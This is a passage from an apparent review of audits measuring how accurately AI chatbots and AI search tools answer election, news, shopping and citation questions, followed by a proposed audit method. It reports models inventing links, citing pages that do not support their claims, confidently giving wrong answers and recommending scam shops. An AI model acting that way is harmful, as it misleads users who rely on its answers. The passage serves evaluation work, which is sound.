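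GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Gemini to 84%, while the other four scored between 61% and 66%. Only about seven answers out of 150 separate the highest and lowest of those four, so with one run per question their order means little. GPT-5.5 beat each of them by at least 35 answers, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores for single states are less reliable because they rest on fewer answers. For example, one model's 27% in North Carolina is 8 answers out of 30.

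Some errors recurred across models. For the 2026 elections, Arizona voters have five calendar days after Election Day to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. Every model except Gemini gave five business days, the limit under an earlier version of the law.

The wording of questions also affected the answers. Utah asks voters for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots but still counts a ballot without one if the signature matches. When a question asked directly about the number, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Across three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. An audit that asked only direct questions would have missed these omissions.

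The models didn't always use search when it was available. Only about a third of the answers without citations were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models probably hadn't searched when they gave no citations.

#### The model or the product

De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that an API may not include the instructions, filters and election safeguards that a company builds into its own app. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes work with partners to direct ChatGPT users to reliable voting information, and the API test may not reflect that work.

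The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes an audit of the products themselves. After a preliminary round of 497 answers in autumn 2025, the researchers collected 402 more in early 2026 from a free ChatGPT account, from Google's AI in an incognito session, and from Google's AI in an account with a history of election-skeptic browsing. The last condition can show whether a user's history changes the answer, which a clean API call can't. The researchers found that the products directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. In the Institute's test, government pages made up 60% of citations for practical questions. The two figures are compatible because the first counts answers that direct voters to a particular site, while the second counts links.

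### False stories in the news

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to test how chatbots and search engines handled 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story. One asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed it had, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" about a monastery that Russia had shelled. In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard entered the 30 questions by hand into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access. NPR collected the ordinary results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and the AI summaries from the first three.

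An answer counted as a full debunk if it opened by correcting the false story, analysed the claim accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots gave a full debunk about three-quarters of the time. NPR then compared how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often.

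The comparison was generous to the search engines. A results page passed if at least one relevant link didn't repeat the false story uncritically, even though a real user might click another link that did. A page of background information could count as relevant. This makes the chatbots' lead more convincing. But the scoring was also lenient toward the chatbots, because a warning buried deep in an answer counted as a challenge. For example, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

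The result for summaries is less certain. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the stories, but Bing showed one for fewer than half, so the finding that Bing's summaries mostly failed is based on fewer than 15 answers.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better second answer. This is his experience rather than a measured result, but it fits the earlier finding that models correct themselves better with outside information than from memory, because the request sends the chatbot back to its sources.

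#### Before and after a fact check

A correction can help a search agent only after someone publishes it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked models about fake content and false claims before and after publishing articles about them, and several models gave misinformation both times. The models tested included Grok and three versions of Gemini (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), and the subjects included AI-generated images, wars and royal fallings-out.

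Comparing answers from before and after a fact check is published is a good way to find out whether publishing it is enough to correct them, and evidently it isn't. It is harder to show that a fact check caused an improvement, since other coverage or ordinary variation between attempts may also explain it. An auditor could separate these causes by asking each question several times before and after publication, and by including false claims that nobody has checked yet. The comparison also needs search to be on, since a model answering from memory can't draw on last week's article, and a gap of more than a day, because some AI search services take that long to pick up changed pages.

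### Shops that aren't what they claim

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same set of questions about 151 brands. The questions included which websites are the top places to buy a brand and whether it ships internationally (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). According to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), two rounds produced 6,795 answers. Risky web addresses appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall.

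Of the 9% of answers that included a risky address, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it, so about 5% of all answers recommended a risky address. "Risky" also covered abandoned addresses, where no shop is operating now but a scammer could set one up.

The share of risky answers fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. This may be a real improvement, but the two rounds were probably different sizes, because the total works out to exactly 15 answers per brand from each service, which can't be split evenly. If the mix of questions also changed, that could explain part of the drop, since questions about regional shops and shipping produced risky addresses 16% of the time.

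Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured, which is a reason to ask for its full list of sites but not to dismiss the result. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* reports from separate data that copycat shops get hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. Podqi used prepared questions, so it couldn't measure how many people follow such links.

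*AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (ConsumerAffairs, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put an invented company next to five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Only the newest, Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out and explained why. The experiment shows how models respond to a fake in their search results, but not how often a fake would appear there, which Podqi's test estimates.

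### Checking the citations

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested whether AI search tools cite news correctly. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into eight tools with live search, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

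The tools rarely declined to answer when they couldn't find the article. They also invented links and cited copies of articles, and the paid tools were confidently wrong more often than the free ones. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT Search answered all 200 queries, getting 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%.

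The Next Web adds that these numbers haven't improved, citing a May 2026 Bloomberg summary of a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. That study ran a different test on different products, so it can't establish a trend. Newer chatbots do well on a related task. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* put 150 questions a day to six chatbots for two weeks in February 2026, all written from that day's BBC reporting. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and Grok 4 got 95.0%. Average accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% for five of the BBC's regional services but only 79.3% for Hindi. Writing the questions on the day the news appears keeps the reference answers current and out of the models' training data. But the questions were multiple choice, and real users don't include the right answer in a list of options.

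The Tow Center's test measures whether a tool can trace a quotation, not whether the pages cited in an ordinary answer support what it says. Checking that requires someone to open the pages. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis did this for Google's AI Overviews and found that the cited sources didn't support about one claim in nine. A small fraction of these claims were fabricated, and the rest had no citation. Google replied that Overviews sometimes combine several pages and run extra searches that users don't see.

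Counting reputable domains is easier, but an auditor learns little from it. The two most accurate models in the election test were GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but government pages made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's. Even a page on the right state's website can show last year's deadline.

### What companies and critics object to

Companies often complain that auditors test old models, as Google did about Full Fact's test. The complaint is fair if the audit makes claims about what the best current model can do. But an auditor who wants to know what the public receives has good reason to test the free default, whatever its age. In the election test, 86% of GPT-5.5's answers were complete, at an average cost of $0.175 each, compared with 51% at $0.017 for DeepSeek, so results from the strongest models would have misrepresented what many voters see. Results from older models may also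 misrepresent newer ones. In the simulated shopping test, the newest of the nine models behaved unlike the others.

Google also told NPR that its questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers offered useful context and links. Asking each question in both neutral and loaded forms partly answers this objection, though the subjects were still falsehoods that states had promoted. Loaded questions aren't necessarily harder. In the election test, the models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of the English loaded questions, while only 71% of their answers to practical questions were accurate and complete. The two figures use different scales, so the gap between them means little, but de la Fuente and colleagues think past fraud claims were easier to refute because journalists had already debunked them. An auditor shouldn't present the results from either kind of question as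 the error rate for ordinary use.

Few audits have a human baseline. The Decoder criticised a BBC study of AI assistants for lacking one, and also suggested adding independent reviewers. NPR's comparison with search engines partly addresses the objection, because it shows what the user would otherwise have seen. The British consumer organisation Which? came closer to a human baseline by having its journalists compete with free versions of five AI tools on 15 personal finance questions, though specialist journalists set a higher standard than most readers would meet.

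De la Fuente and colleagues call their results a snapshot because they ran each question only once. Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims, asked each service 220 shopping questions five times and found a repeatable factual conflict on 86% of them, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). Repeating the questions makes it less likely that the conflicts are one-off errors, but disagreement alone doesn't show which service is wrong.

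For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, and 22 of the questions were graded by hand. None of the models repeated the core misinformation on the most sensitive civic questions. Some presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Asking daily reveals answers that change, but an audit would need several answers on the same day to tell a random error from a change in the model or the web.

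### A plan for an audit

The plan below combines the better parts of these audits. The sizes are a matter of judgement.

The auditor starts by sampling questions from groups that differ in how quickly their answers change, because a test of only stable facts will overstate a search product's reliability and a test of only breaking news will understate it. Real search logs or questions collected from users are the best source. Thirty questions in each of four groups is a workable size.

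| How the answer behaves | Example | When to check the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Which animal first orbited the Earth? | Once |
| Changes over months or years | How long do Arizona voters have to fix a signature? | At the start and end of testing |
| Changes within days | What does this laptop cost? | Within the hour of each attempt |
| Has no answer | How many eggs do tigers lay? | Once, to confirm the premise is false |

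Each reference answer needs a source, the date it began to apply and the date someone last checked it, because answers about changing facts quickly go out of date. If a fact changes during the test, the auditor grades each response against the reference answer that was correct when the product responded. Reference answers should also distinguish required details from those that are only helpful, so that the auditor can count wrong and incomplete responses separately.

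The auditor then asks every question five times on the same day, each time in a clean account and a fresh conversation, and records the product, the model name shown, the location and whether the product searched. Four products give 2,400 answers, as many as in the election audit. The report should give the share of questions answered correctly in all five runs next to the average accuracy. If a product is right 70% of the time, the standard error is about 4 points over all 120 questions and about 8 within a group of 30, so the test can detect only large differences between groups. An auditor who needs the API to ask this many questions should also ask some of them in the app and measure how much the results differ.

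Repeating the whole test a month later shows whether a product has changed. The auditor should subtract the disagreement between same-day repeats from the disagreement between the two rounds, as Ning and Li did when they changed a search index.

Next, the auditor opens every page cited for the claims that answer the question, saves a copy and checks whether the page supports those claims. The auditor grades this support separately from whether the answer is correct. Together, the two grades roughly indicate what went wrong, even without access to the product's logs.

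| | The cited page supports the answer | It doesn't, or there is no citation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The user can verify it | Perhaps from memory, and the user can't verify it |
| Wrong answer | The page is outdated, false or about something else | The model misread the page or invented the claim |

Audits should count refusals separately from false answers. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims on 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. BeSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) adds that refusals fell from 31% to 0% over the same period. The share of answers that were neither false nor refused therefore rose from 51% to 65%. If each false answer subtracts one point and each of these other answers adds one, the score per 100 prompts fell only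 slightly, from 33 (51 − 18) to 30 (65 − 35), even though the rate of false answers nearly doubled. Publishing all three counts lets readers apply their own weights.

Finally, the auditor should publish a random half of the questions, with their answers and reference keys, and keep the other half for the next round. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Fixes like these help anyone who asks the same question, but repeating the published test would then make the product look better than it is.
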